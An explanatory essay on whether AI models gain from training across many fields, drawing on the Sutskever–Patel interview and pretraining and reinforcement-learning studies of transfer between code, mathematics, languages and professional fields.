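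### Sutskever and Patel on specialisation

In November 2025, Patel spoke with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. They discussed a future AI that learns on the job as a person does, and Patel asked why the first company to build one wouldn't keep all the gains.

Sutskever answered that this hadn't happened so far. Whenever one company made an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar, and prices fell. He expected companies to compete by specialising, each becoming much better than the others at a different complicated area of the economy, such as litigation. Patel objected that a learner of this kind could learn any of these jobs. Sutskever agreed, but said the company already in a field would have used a huge amount of computing and gained a huge amount of experience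 to become so good, and a rival wouldn't want to start learning the same things.

Patel replied that this would require many companies to have the learner at about the same time. If one company had it first, he said, that company could put a copy into every job in the economy and let each copy learn its job. Sutskever called this "a valid argument", but said he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way.

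The cost model supports Sutskever if transfer is low. Suppose a litigation company has spent 0.3B on its field. At t = 0.1, a generalist with a budget of B spread over 20 fields has effective training of 0.145B in litigation. It would have to spend another 0.155B there to catch up, and might well decide not to. At t = 0.5, the generalist is already ahead, with 0.525B. A specialist's accumulated learning protects it only to the extent that a generalist can't gain the same learning from other fields.

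The specialists in the 20 fields have spent 6B between them. To match a specialist of that size in every field, Patel's company would also have to spend 6B at t = 0, so it could succeed only by being very rich. It would need about 2.1B at t = 0.1 and about 0.6B at t = 0.5. Patel's argument therefore does not need high transfer, but high transfer makes it much stronger.

Earlier in the interview, Patel imagined the copies merging what they had learned into one model that knew every job. That model would be a generalist and would benefit from transfer. If merging doesn't work, perhaps because the lessons interfere with each other, the company would own 20 specialist models instead. Sutskever would then be right that specialised models win, but one company could still own them all, as Patel said. The outcome would depend less on transfer than on whether other companies can build the learner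 too. Sutskever thought a first product would show rivals that such a learner was possible, though not how to build it, and that they would then try to work it out.

Two practical points favour Sutskever: a copy can learn a job only where a customer lets it work, and in litigation or medicine it may wait months or years to find out whether it did well. Money can't speed that up much. He also argued that large developers spread their computing over many products and lines of research, so a focused company is less far behind than its funding suggests. He has an interest in this being true, since his company, SSI, had raised less in total than OpenAI reportedly spends on experiments in a year, as Patel pointed out. In the cost model, dividing B by n represents this dilution, and transfer makes up for it.

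Sutskever's other remarks in the interview imply that transfer is high in pretraining and low in reinforcement learning. He said that more pretraining made models better at everything more or less uniformly, while developers choose reinforcement learning tasks one skill at a time. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but does less well in a later career than a student who practised for 100 hours. He also thinks that rival models are so alike because of pretraining, and that they begin to differ with reinforcement learning. If he is right, specialist models should become more common as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

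### Whether a company that falls behind can specialise

The transfer rate also affects how hard AI companies have to race each other. At t = 0.1, a company that can spend only a fifth as much as the leader can put everything into one field and have effective training of 0.2B there, against the leader's 0.145B. It can then survive as the best in that field without matching the leader anywhere else. To do this at t = 0.5, it would need more than half of the leader's budget, and at t = 0.9 more than 90%. With transfer that high, the company can't become the best in any field by specializing, so it has to keep up with the leader in general or leave the market.

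The leader could respond by spending more on the contested field. At t = 0.1, it would have to raise that field's share of its budget from 5% to about 11% to match the specialist. It can match one or two specialists within its existing budget, but matching specialists in all 20 fields at once would take a budget about 38% larger. A specialist in a profitable field is therefore in more danger when it is the leader's only specialist rival than when it is one of many.

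Companies in close competition may cut corners on safety to release a model first. Korinek and Vipra warn that efforts to make the market more competitive may therefore conflict with efforts to make AI safe. In an earlier version of their paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, they noted that a concentrated market might let developers take more account of the risks, but with higher prices and more power in few hands. Specialisation might allow several companies to survive with less pressure on each, since a company loses less from a three-month delay when its customers have no close substitute. But it would not help if two or three companies chose the same field, and companies tend to choose the most lucrative fields.

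Specialisation would slow competition least in programming and AI research. A model that is good at these helps its developer build the next model for every field, so a lead there can become a lead in medicine or law a year later, even if learning to program doesn't make the same model better at medicine or law. A company that specialises in law can still be overtaken in law by a rival that does AI research faster. The leading companies would have reason to keep racing in AI research even if skills turned out to transfer little between ordinary professions.

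## Pretraining experiments on transfer between fields

Pretraining experiments on transfer vary only the training data. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance* (Petty, 2025) did this in two ways. In the "competitive" setting, the total amount of training text stays fixed, so code replaces an equal amount of English. The "additive" setting keeps the amount of English fixed and adds code to it. This isolates transfer, though it also gives the model more training overall. A gain in the competitive setting is stronger evidence, because the code must help more than the English it replaced.

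Older evidence is less direct. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that as models got better at predicting the kind of text they trained on, they also got better at predicting other kinds, with a roughly constant gap between the two. But researchers have to vary the mix of training text to learn whether text from one field helps in another.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed transfer as an amount of data. Working at OpenAI, they pretrained models on English text, trained them further on code in the programming language Python, and compared them with models of the same size that had trained only on Python. The "effective data transferred" is the extra Python that a Python-only model would have needed to do equally well. When Python was scarce, the results followed a simple formula:

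D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters, D_F is the amount of Python in the further training, and N is the number of parameters. The other three symbols are constants estimated from the experiments, where k sets the overall level, α describes how D_T grows with D_F, and β describes how it grows with N. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

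Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

English pretraining was thus worth about 475 times as much Python as the model actually trained on. (The formula is a fit to many runs. Hernandez and colleagues' measured curves for this particular case give a multiple of about 1,000.)

With ten times as much Python, D_T grows only 1.5-fold, to 215 million characters, and the multiple falls from 475 to 72. Python files contain English words in their comments and names, as well as the general patterns of orderly text, so a model with plenty of Python can learn from it much of what English would have taught. With enough Python, pretraining on English even did harm. Small pretrained models never caught up with Python-only models, however much Python they trained on. Hernandez and colleagues called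 this "ossification", as if pretraining had made the parameters too rigid to adapt. They did not try to fix the problem by tuning, and they thought large models might behave differently.

The multiple of 475 is large mainly because the model had so little Python. The English corpus held 24 billion characters and was worth 142 million characters of Python, or about 0.6% of its size. Hernandez and colleagues put the figure at about 0.3% for their larger models before any training on Python. These percentages correspond to a transfer rate of 0.003 to 0.006 in the previous section's cost model. To check whether stray Python in the English text explained the result, the researchers mixed in a further 0.3% of Python. If stray Python were responsible, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python, but the amount rose 4.5-fold, so most of the effect was real transfer.

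English is therefore very valuable to a developer who has almost no Python, but it is a poor substitute for more Python when the developer can get it. Other programming languages were a better substitute, though still a limited one. When they made up half of the pretraining text, D_T in the example above was nearly four times as large as with English alone.

### Adding code to general text

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Cohere tested transfer in the other direction, from code to ordinary language. For *To Code, or Not to Code?*, first released in 2024, they trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they trained small models on 200 billion tokens each and varied the share of code from 0% to 100%. A model trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on tests of reasoning in ordinary language than a model trained on no code, although it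 had seen a quarter less non-code text. On tests of factual knowledge, it scored 3.4% lower than the no-code model, and a model trained on 75% code scored 31% lower. A model trained only on code did worse than the no-code model on both kinds of test.

The order of training mattered too. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, despite seeing less than half as much text. But it scored about 14% lower on factual knowledge. A model that started with equal parts code and text, then moved to mostly text, scored 8.2% higher than the text-only model on reasoning and 4.1% higher on factual knowledge.

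These gains came from training on another field, but training on the field itself had a far larger effect. On programming tests, the all-code model scored 2.6 times as high as the model with 25% code. A company that wanted only a programming model, and had enough code, would have wasted most of its budget on the text.

Later studies confirm that code helps some abilities and harms others. Petty found that it improved arithmetic and tasks whose answers have a formal structure, but could harm factual knowledge and purely linguistic tasks. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared training mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained with a larger share of code did better on science questions and social reasoning but worse on physical reasoning, perhaps because code rarely describes the physical world. Scores on different tests of judging whether one sentence follows from another moved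 in opposite directions. These correlations are rough because the study compared only three shares of code.

*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) may explain the pattern. The models it tested had to follow a chain of relationships between people and name the person at the end. Some trained on single facts, some on worked examples of following a chain, and some on both. On questions that needed facts missing from the worked examples, the mixtures beat either kind of data alone, and the longest chains required a larger share of facts. If code works like the worked examples and ordinary text supplies the facts, a moderate amount of code should help with reasoning and too much should hurt, as Aryabumi and colleagues found. Training on code could then improve a medical model's reasoning, but the model would still need medical text to learn medicine.

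### Adding languages

The largest public set of transfer experiments is *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of human languages by Google and several universities. It used 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

To measure which languages help which, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on equal parts of two languages. They counted how many tokens each model needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. A model that needs exactly twice as many tokens in total scores 0, meaning the second language neither helped nor hurt. They measured about 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 matrix from runs that used less compute.

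Related languages often helped each other, as Spanish and Portuguese did. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely predicted how much B helped A. Most pairs interfered, though. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. At −0.23, the bilingual model needs 2.23 times as many tokens in total as a model trained only on the target language, and so about 12% more text in that language. In the cost model, these scores correspond to transfer rates of about −0.10 and −0.16.

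These scores come from models of a fixed size, in which two languages have to share the same parameters. A developer who adds languages can also enlarge the model. Longpre and colleagues therefore fitted a formula for the error L in each language when K languages get equal shares of the training data:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text in the language concerned, and L∞ is the error that no amount of training removes. The estimated φ is 0.11, so adding languages requires a larger model. The estimated ψ is −0.04, so each language then needs slightly less text of its own, because training on the others helps.

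Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in *ATLAS*, a summary on Google's research site, worked out what it takes to double the number of languages without getting worse at any of them. The model must be 1.18 times as large and train on 1.66 times as much text, which is 83% as much per language. Computing for training is proportional to size times text, so it rises 1.18 × 1.66 = 1.96 times. Two separate models, each covering half of the languages, would take 2 times the original computing. The degree of scope is

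S = (2 − 1.96) / 1.96 = 0.02

or a saving of about 2%. It grows slowly with the number of languages. Computing rises in proportion to K^0.97, so one model for 50 languages would cost about 44 times as much as a model for one, against 50 times for separate models. That makes S about 0.12. The exponent is so close to 1 that a small error in the fit would turn the saving into a loss.

The combined model is also 18% larger, so it costs about 18% more to run for each word it reads or writes. For a model with many users, that could easily outweigh a 2% saving in training. But the calculation leaves out research and engineering, which a developer pays for only once with a single model. It also ignores the scarcity of text in some languages, where needing 17% less text may matter more than the computing.

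*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* proposed the simpler hypothesis that a model's error in one family of languages depends only on that family's share of the data, which would mean no transfer between families. Longpre and colleagues found that the resulting formula made poor predictions for their largest models. Their own formula made much better predictions for new data mixtures once it included separate terms for the most important partner languages. So transfer between languages exists, even though the net saving is tiny.

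Transfer between professional fields could be stronger or weaker than transfer between languages. It could be stronger because law and medicine in English share a vocabulary and grammar, and a shared script was the best predictor of how much one language helped another in the ATLAS matrix. It could be weaker because a court decision contains few facts that a doctor needs, while web pages in French and German describe much the same world. Much of what law and medicine share is also ordinary English, which a medical model can learn from any general text without training on law.

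Longpre and colleagues also made single-language specialists in two ways, training some models from scratch and continuing to train others that had already seen a trillion tokens in about 420 languages. Among models with 2 billion parameters, those with multilingual training performed better for the same additional compute until they had trained on a further 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. After that, the models trained from scratch were ahead, which resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw. Developers building a model for a profession with only 10 billion tokens of its own text would have to repeat all of it at least 14 times to reach that point, so they would usually do better to start from a general model.

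### Why fields compete inside a small model

The main explanation for negative transfer is limited capacity, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite in favour of specialists. Every training step adjusts shared parameters, so a change that improves predictions about contracts may slightly worsen predictions about proteins. A larger model has more capacity for both, so the harm should fall as models grow. Longpre and colleagues found that pairs of languages that interfered with each other in small models did so less in larger ones.

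Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, put the same idea into a formula for models that train on two kinds of data, such as text and speech, or code and molecules written as strings of symbols. The error of the joint model is the average error of two separate models, plus an interaction term:

interaction = −C + A / N^α + B / D^β

C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, and D is the total amount of data. The other two terms measure competition, and they shrink as the model and the data grow. Joint training works better than separate training once C is larger than the competition. Aghajanyan and colleagues used runs with up to 6.7 billion parameters to predict that competition between speech and text would disappear at 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They trained a model of that size, and it did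 better than separate models for speech and text.

The successful prediction is good evidence that the formula works for that pair. But the formula assumes that competition fades to nothing and that C stays constant, so it implies that any two kinds of data with something in common will eventually help each other. Measurements are needed to find out whether the necessary size is affordable for a pair such as law and protein design.

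Developers can also reduce competition by changing the model's design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of the model's many "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters. Tokens about law and tokens about proteins can then use largely different parameters. The model can also be much larger without needing proportionally more computation to run, because each token uses only a small part of it.

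Mixture-of-experts designs don't remove interference entirely. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained 268 such models on text, images and sound, with up to 8.3 billion parameters. In each model, the router picked 2 of 16 experts for each token, and one further expert handled every token. Images still interfered strongly with sound, and text and images with each other, while sound did almost no harm to either. Khandelwal and colleagues describe the competition as a loss of effective size:

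N_eff = N × e^(c × (1 − h))

Here h is the share of the data that belongs to the field being studied, and c is negative when other data takes up model capacity. If c were −0.5, a model with half of its data from outside the field would perform as if it had 78% of its parameters. The experiment used only mixture-of-experts models, so it did not measure how much worse an ordinary design would have done.

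Khandelwal and colleagues also added images and sound to a model that had already trained on text. Their formula predicted the text error well when text made up 80% of the new data, but at only 20% the error jumped and did not settle. Developers who turn a generalist into a specialist risk a similar loss of the model's earlier abilities.

### Predicting the effect of a mixture

A data-mixture scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error in each field from the share of training data each field receives. Developers want to fit one on cheap small models and use it to choose the mixture for an expensive one. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys the attempts, which include a 2026 law that combines the mixture, model size and the amount of data. Sedova and colleagues' law is for cases where text is scarce in one field, and the recommended share can be calculated from only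 the size of that field's text and the computing budget.

The interaction between fields is the part of these laws that bears on economies of scope, and researchers understand it least. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison in which no mixing method consistently beat giving every field an equal share, because none of the formulas captured interactions properly. Researchers also disagree about whether the best mixture for a small model remains the best for a large one. The same review cites work in which the same shares did best at every size, while Longpre and colleagues cite evidence that the best shares change with size.

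Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated interactions between types of training data from 52 existing open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. Mathematics in the training data was associated with faster improvement at programming, and books and encyclopedias with slower improvement. Code seemed to work especially well combined with mathematics or science, while mathematics and books together did worse than their separate effects implied.

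These are associations between models that also differ in other ways. The fitted coefficient for mathematics on one programming test is nearly three times the coefficient for code, which is hard to take literally. Adding interactions between pairs of fields raised the share of variation explained in models held out from the fit only from 90.6% to 91.2%.

Hamidieh and colleagues then trained small models on the mixtures their law ranked best and worst for programming, mathematics and following instructions. The mixture ranked best beat the one ranked worst in all six comparisons, at 30 million and 150 million parameters, though in one case an equal mixture did better than both. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the best mixture for programming consisted largely of code and mathematics, and the worst largely of books and encyclopedias. Much of the difference may therefore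 come from training on code.

### From small models to the frontier

The largest model in these experiments had 30 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Some open models now have about a trillion. Extrapolating to them is difficult because there are two opposing effects. Fields compete less in larger models, which favours generalists. But developers of larger models have far more data in important fields, and transfer helps a field less when it has plenty of its own data.

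Under Hernandez and colleagues' formula, if the model becomes 1,000 times larger and the amount of Python stays the same, English pretraining is worth roughly 14 times as much Python as before. If the amount of Python also grows 1,000-fold, the value of pretraining relative to the Python available falls to about 1/21 of what it was. The formula applies only while Python is scarce, so these figures shouldn't be extrapolated far. Even so, as models grow, general training should become more valuable in fields where text is limited, such as rare diseases, and less valuable in fields where developers can keep adding data, such as programming.

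The tests are also very different from professional work. Most of these studies measure how well a model predicts text. Hamidieh and colleagues had to score open-ended tasks by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, because small models almost never produced it. None of their 11 benchmarks covers medicine or law. The studies also don't show whether fields that help each other in pretraining still do so in reinforcement learning.

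## Reinforcement learning experiments on transfer between fields

Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Sutskever's remarks imply that this training transfers less between fields than pretraining does, which would favour specialists. Since mid-2025, several teams have trained models on one field and tested them on others. The training improved performance in some of the other fields and worsened it in others, and the results depended heavily on the starting model.

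Most of these experiments use a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times, often 16, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail. It also learns only from its own attempts, so it cannot pick up a method it never tries.

### Which fields gain from training elsewhere

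Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They started from the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model. For each size, they trained six copies, each on 3,000 problems from a different field, and a seventh on all 18,000.

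The model improved at mathematics, code and science even when it was trained on another field, but it improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on those fields. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which had covered the first three fields heavily and so given the model skills that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out. They did not vary the pretraining, so this is still a guess. Even in mathematics and code, training on other fields helped mainly on the easier tests, and much less on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems.

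The copy trained on all six fields did about as well in each field as the copy trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. Both trained on the same 3,000 problems from that field, so the 15,000 problems from the other five fields did little harm but usually didn't help much. On this evidence, the developer of a generalist model has to pay almost the full cost of reinforcement learning for each field. The comparison was slightly unfair to the specialists because the researchers kept the version of each copy with the highest average score across all 13 tests, which may not have been the version that was best in its own field.

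The choice of problems within a field matters too. In the Guru study, training the smaller model on hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture raised its score on AMC, another mathematics competition, from 52.1% to 58.4%, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 82.3% to 73.1%. That trade would suit the developer of a specialist mathematics model but might not suit the developer of a generalist.

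Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found more interference. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on mathematics, code or logic puzzles, using both the base version and an "instruct" version that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training the base version on competition mathematics raised its average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1% but lowered its average coding score from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training it instead on CountDown, a number game, lowered its coding score to 29.6%. The instruct version also got better at puzzles and worse at coding after training on competition mathematics.

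Some of the gain on puzzles probably comes from learning how to present an answer. The base version started at 0.3% on one of the two puzzle tests, and every kind of training, even coding, raised its score to between 18% and 35%. The instruct version started at 31.5% on the same test, and mathematics training lowered its score slightly. On the other test, which involves working out who is lying, competition mathematics helped both versions (from 18% to 27% and from 10% to 25%), so some skill does seem to transfer from mathematics to puzzles.

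Some of the harm to coding may also be due to format. After puzzle training, the base version's score on MBPP, another test of short programs, fell from 64.8% to 51.8%, but the same trained model scored 64.4% with a different prompt layout.

Li and colleagues also trained models on combinations of fields. Training on both mathematics and code hardly changed the scores on either. The base version trained on both scored 47.2% on mathematics and 75.1% on code, compared with 47.5% and 74.0% for the respective specialists. A model trained on mathematics, code and puzzles had the best overall average, 56.6%, but scored only 49.7% on puzzles, compared with 62.0% for the puzzle specialist.

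### Transfer to law, finance and medicine

Mathematics, code and logic puzzles have exact answers that follow from explicit rules. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains from reinforcement learning extend to less structured fields. They compared 18 open-weight models trained with reinforcement learning against the models they were made from, using 16 tests that included law, finance and medicine. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model was trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points in other fields.

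Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse in their own fields, and three that lost 23 to 28 points outside their fields account for the whole average loss. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 points on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on questions from other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and improved at code, but it got so much worse at the other subjects that its overall score outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. The code copy also got worse at the other subjects. The copy trained on other subjects improved at mathematics but got worse on tests of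 the subjects it was trained on. Its training evidently failed, so its results are little evidence of whether training on law, for example, helps with medicine.

The results for medicine and law are also weak. One finance model's score on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Guessing would score far higher, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form both before and after training.

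The researchers repeated the mathematics training on another model, Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. They stress that the gain in mathematics exceeded the change elsewhere by about 5 points in both models. For a developer, though, it matters more that the training lowered scores in other fields in the original model but raised them slightly in Llama.

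In pretraining, larger models show less interference between fields. Hu and colleagues did not find the same effect in reinforcement learning. As model size increased, gains in the training field rose more than gains in other fields. However, the largest model they tested had only 32 billion parameters.

### Mathematics training and general ability

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its scores also rose on tests of coding (LiveCodeBench, from 29.7% to 40.6%), graduate-level science (GPQA, from 42.6% to 57.7%) and medical reasoning (HeadQA, from 37.6% to 40.2%).

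They measured transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index was 79.6% for other kinds of reasoning, but nearly all of this comes from one planning test, ACPBench, on which the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the index is about 15%. The starting score of 10.7% looks too low, because a later study measured the same base model at 54.3%.

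Huan and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. This copy averaged 49.8% in mathematics, almost as high as the copy trained by reinforcement learning. But its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the reinforcement learning copy scored 70.0%. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts and so changes it less. Measurements of the two copies' internal activity and word probabilities fit this explanation. A developer who wants a specialist that keeps its general abilities therefore has reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

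Skill with tools may transfer better than mathematical reasoning alone. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems while letting them write and run programs. On three tests of science and general reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2%, against 44.7% for Alibaba's own instruct version without tools. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 62.0% and 51.8%. Tools alone do not explain the gain, because giving the smaller instruct version the same tools without the training lowered its average to 38.7%. Chemists and mathematicians can both use a program to solve an equation, so it makes sense that this skill carries over, though it would help less with a contract dispute.

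### The same training in two different models

The most informative comparison comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a different team from the one behind Guru. They took 48,000 of Huan's mathematics problems and used them to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Each model trained for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. The researchers then gave both models four mathematics tests and 14 others. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, before and after training:

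| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
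| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. On two of those eight, at least one model's score changed by less than a point, which could be chance, but on the other six both changed by more than two points. Overall, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests and Gemma on four.

So there may be no single transfer rate from mathematics to science, because transfer depends on the model as well as the fields. A developer therefore cannot safely take the rate from someone else's experiment. Results can differ even with the same model and problems. Qwen's scores for following instructions and for spotting false statements rose slightly in Huan's run, but both fell by more than 6 points in Cheng's.

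However, Alibaba had only pretrained this version of Qwen, while Google had already fine-tuned Gemma to follow instructions. Gemma also learned much less mathematics from the training, so it had less to transfer. The difference in direction may therefore come from each model's stage of training rather than from anything particular to Qwen or Gemma. Training both the base and instruct versions of each model would help separate these explanations.

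### How a change of strategy can help or hurt

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a two-stage model of reasoning. The AI first chooses a strategy, such as algebra or trying every case, and then carries it out. For each strategy that works for the problem, the chance of success is the chance of choosing it times the chance of carrying it out correctly. The AI's overall chance of success is the sum of these products.

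Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards the strategies that work in mathematics, so the AI uses them more often there. Because it represents different problems in partly similar ways, the strategies it uses also shift on problems it never trained on. Its score on a new task rises if the favoured strategies work there, but falls if the task needs a strategy that training has made rarer, even though the AI could still carry out that strategy.

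With only two strategies, the size of the shift follows a simple rule. The odds of choosing one over the other on the new task become

new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^c

where c measures how similarly the AI represents the two problems. With several training problems, their effects multiply.

Suppose an AI can either calculate an answer step by step or recall it from memory. Before training, it calculates half the time on a mathematics problem, or odds of 1. Training raises this to 90%, or odds of 9. Before training, it calculated 40% of the time on a new task, or odds of 2/3. If c is 0.5, the new odds are 2/3 × 9^0.5 = 2, so it now calculates 67% of the time on that task.

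If the AI carries out either strategy correctly 90% of the time, its score rises from 36% to 60% on a new task where only calculation works, and falls from 54% to 30% on one where only recall works. The fall happens because the AI tries recall less often, not because it has become worse at recalling facts.

The same training can push another AI the opposite way if it represents the tasks differently. For example, with c = −0.5, the new odds are 2/3 ÷ 3 = 2/9, so the AI calculates only 18% of the time. When there are more than two strategies, two AIs can also diverge because they started with different preferences.

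Some evidence supports this account. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after training, and had another language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, eight of the original answers used a fast search method, six compared every pair of numbers and two did something else. After training on mathematics alone, all 16 used the fast search. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original 16, though the original model might have used it if asked more often.

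Reinforcement learning roughly doubled Qwen's single-try success rate on AIME 2024 problems, from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 tries at each problem, the original model solved 27 of the 30 and the trained model solved 25. Most of the gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve occasionally. This fits the Guru study's explanation that training in one field most easily improves a model's performance in other fields that pretraining covered well, since a model must already have a working strategy before training can reinforce it.

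The account is much less well tested where transfer is harmful. Qwen improved on all six tests in the strategy analysis, and the researchers did not analyse Gemma's strategies. They also did not measure c, so the theory explains the opposite results after the fact but cannot yet predict them. One failure they describe looks more like a bad habit than a poor choice of strategy. When asked to look up facts about axolotls, the trained Qwen made the correct request, but then generated further conversation and repeated its requests.

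### Whether a specialist keeps its other skills

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *ROSS*, provide newer evidence of transfer between mathematics and code. They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and ran reinforcement learning separately on each field. These are the averages before and after:

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
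|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 39.7% |
| After training on mathematics | 75.2% | 41.2% |
| After training on code | 74.2% | 42.1% |

Mathematics training improved code performance about 63% as much as code training did, and code training improved mathematics performance about 58% as much as mathematics training did. These ratios are unreliable estimates of transfer because the gains were only 1 to 2 points and the two runs differed in length. One of the two coding scores fell slightly after mathematics training. The code specialist's training was also not well matched to its tests, since the model had to work out a program's inputs or outputs in training but write programs in the tests.

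The researchers then trained each specialist further on successful answers from its own earlier reinforcement learning. Their method, ROSS, skips the mistakes and detours in those answers. The mathematics specialist's code average rose from 41.2% to 44.2%, matching the code specialist's average after the same training. The code specialist's mathematics average rose from 74.2% to 75.0%. Both also improved at using tools over several turns. The code specialist's score for following instructions fell by 0.4 points.

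Imitation did much more damage in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where the models copied solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten. The source of the answers probably explains much of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained the mathematics specialist on all of its own successful answers, including their mistakes and detours, it did even better on code and instructions than it did with ROSS. Those answers were close to what the model would normally write, so learning from them changed it less. A specialist's developer can therefore keep most of the base model's breadth, but mainly by relying on what the model can already do.

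### Whether training on hundreds of kinds of task would generalize

These experiments are small by the standards of leading developers, with models of 1.5 billion to 35 billion parameters and no more than six fields in any controlled run. Training on one field may transfer badly only because it is so narrow. A model pretrained only on code is also poor at ordinary reasoning, and broad pretraining fixes that. Reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task might similarly improve transfer. Amodei's view that a broad distribution of training data is one of the few things that matter would support this if it also applies to reinforcement learning. The Guru study likewise suggests that skill in several hard fields requires either examples from each or much more diverse data.

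If the strategy account is right, training on more fields should help somewhat. In the example above, mathematics training made recall rarer. Adding a second field that is equally similar to the new task, and rewards recall as strongly as mathematics rewards calculation, would cancel the shift and return the AI to calculating 40% of the time. With enough fields, training should eliminate fewer useful strategies. But to do better than it did before training, the AI has to learn which strategy suits which task, and researchers disagree about whether it can do that for a field it has never trained on.

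The best 2026 evidence for breadth is a further run by Cheng and colleagues. They added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems and trained Qwen for the same number of steps, so code replaced some of the mathematics. The model was still better at mathematics than the one trained on mathematics alone, scoring 46.2% instead of 33.1% on AIME 2024. It also did better on eight of the 11 tests that covered neither mathematics nor code. This favours generalists, since even a developer who cared only about mathematics should have included the code. However, this was a single run, and it only tested adding a second field.

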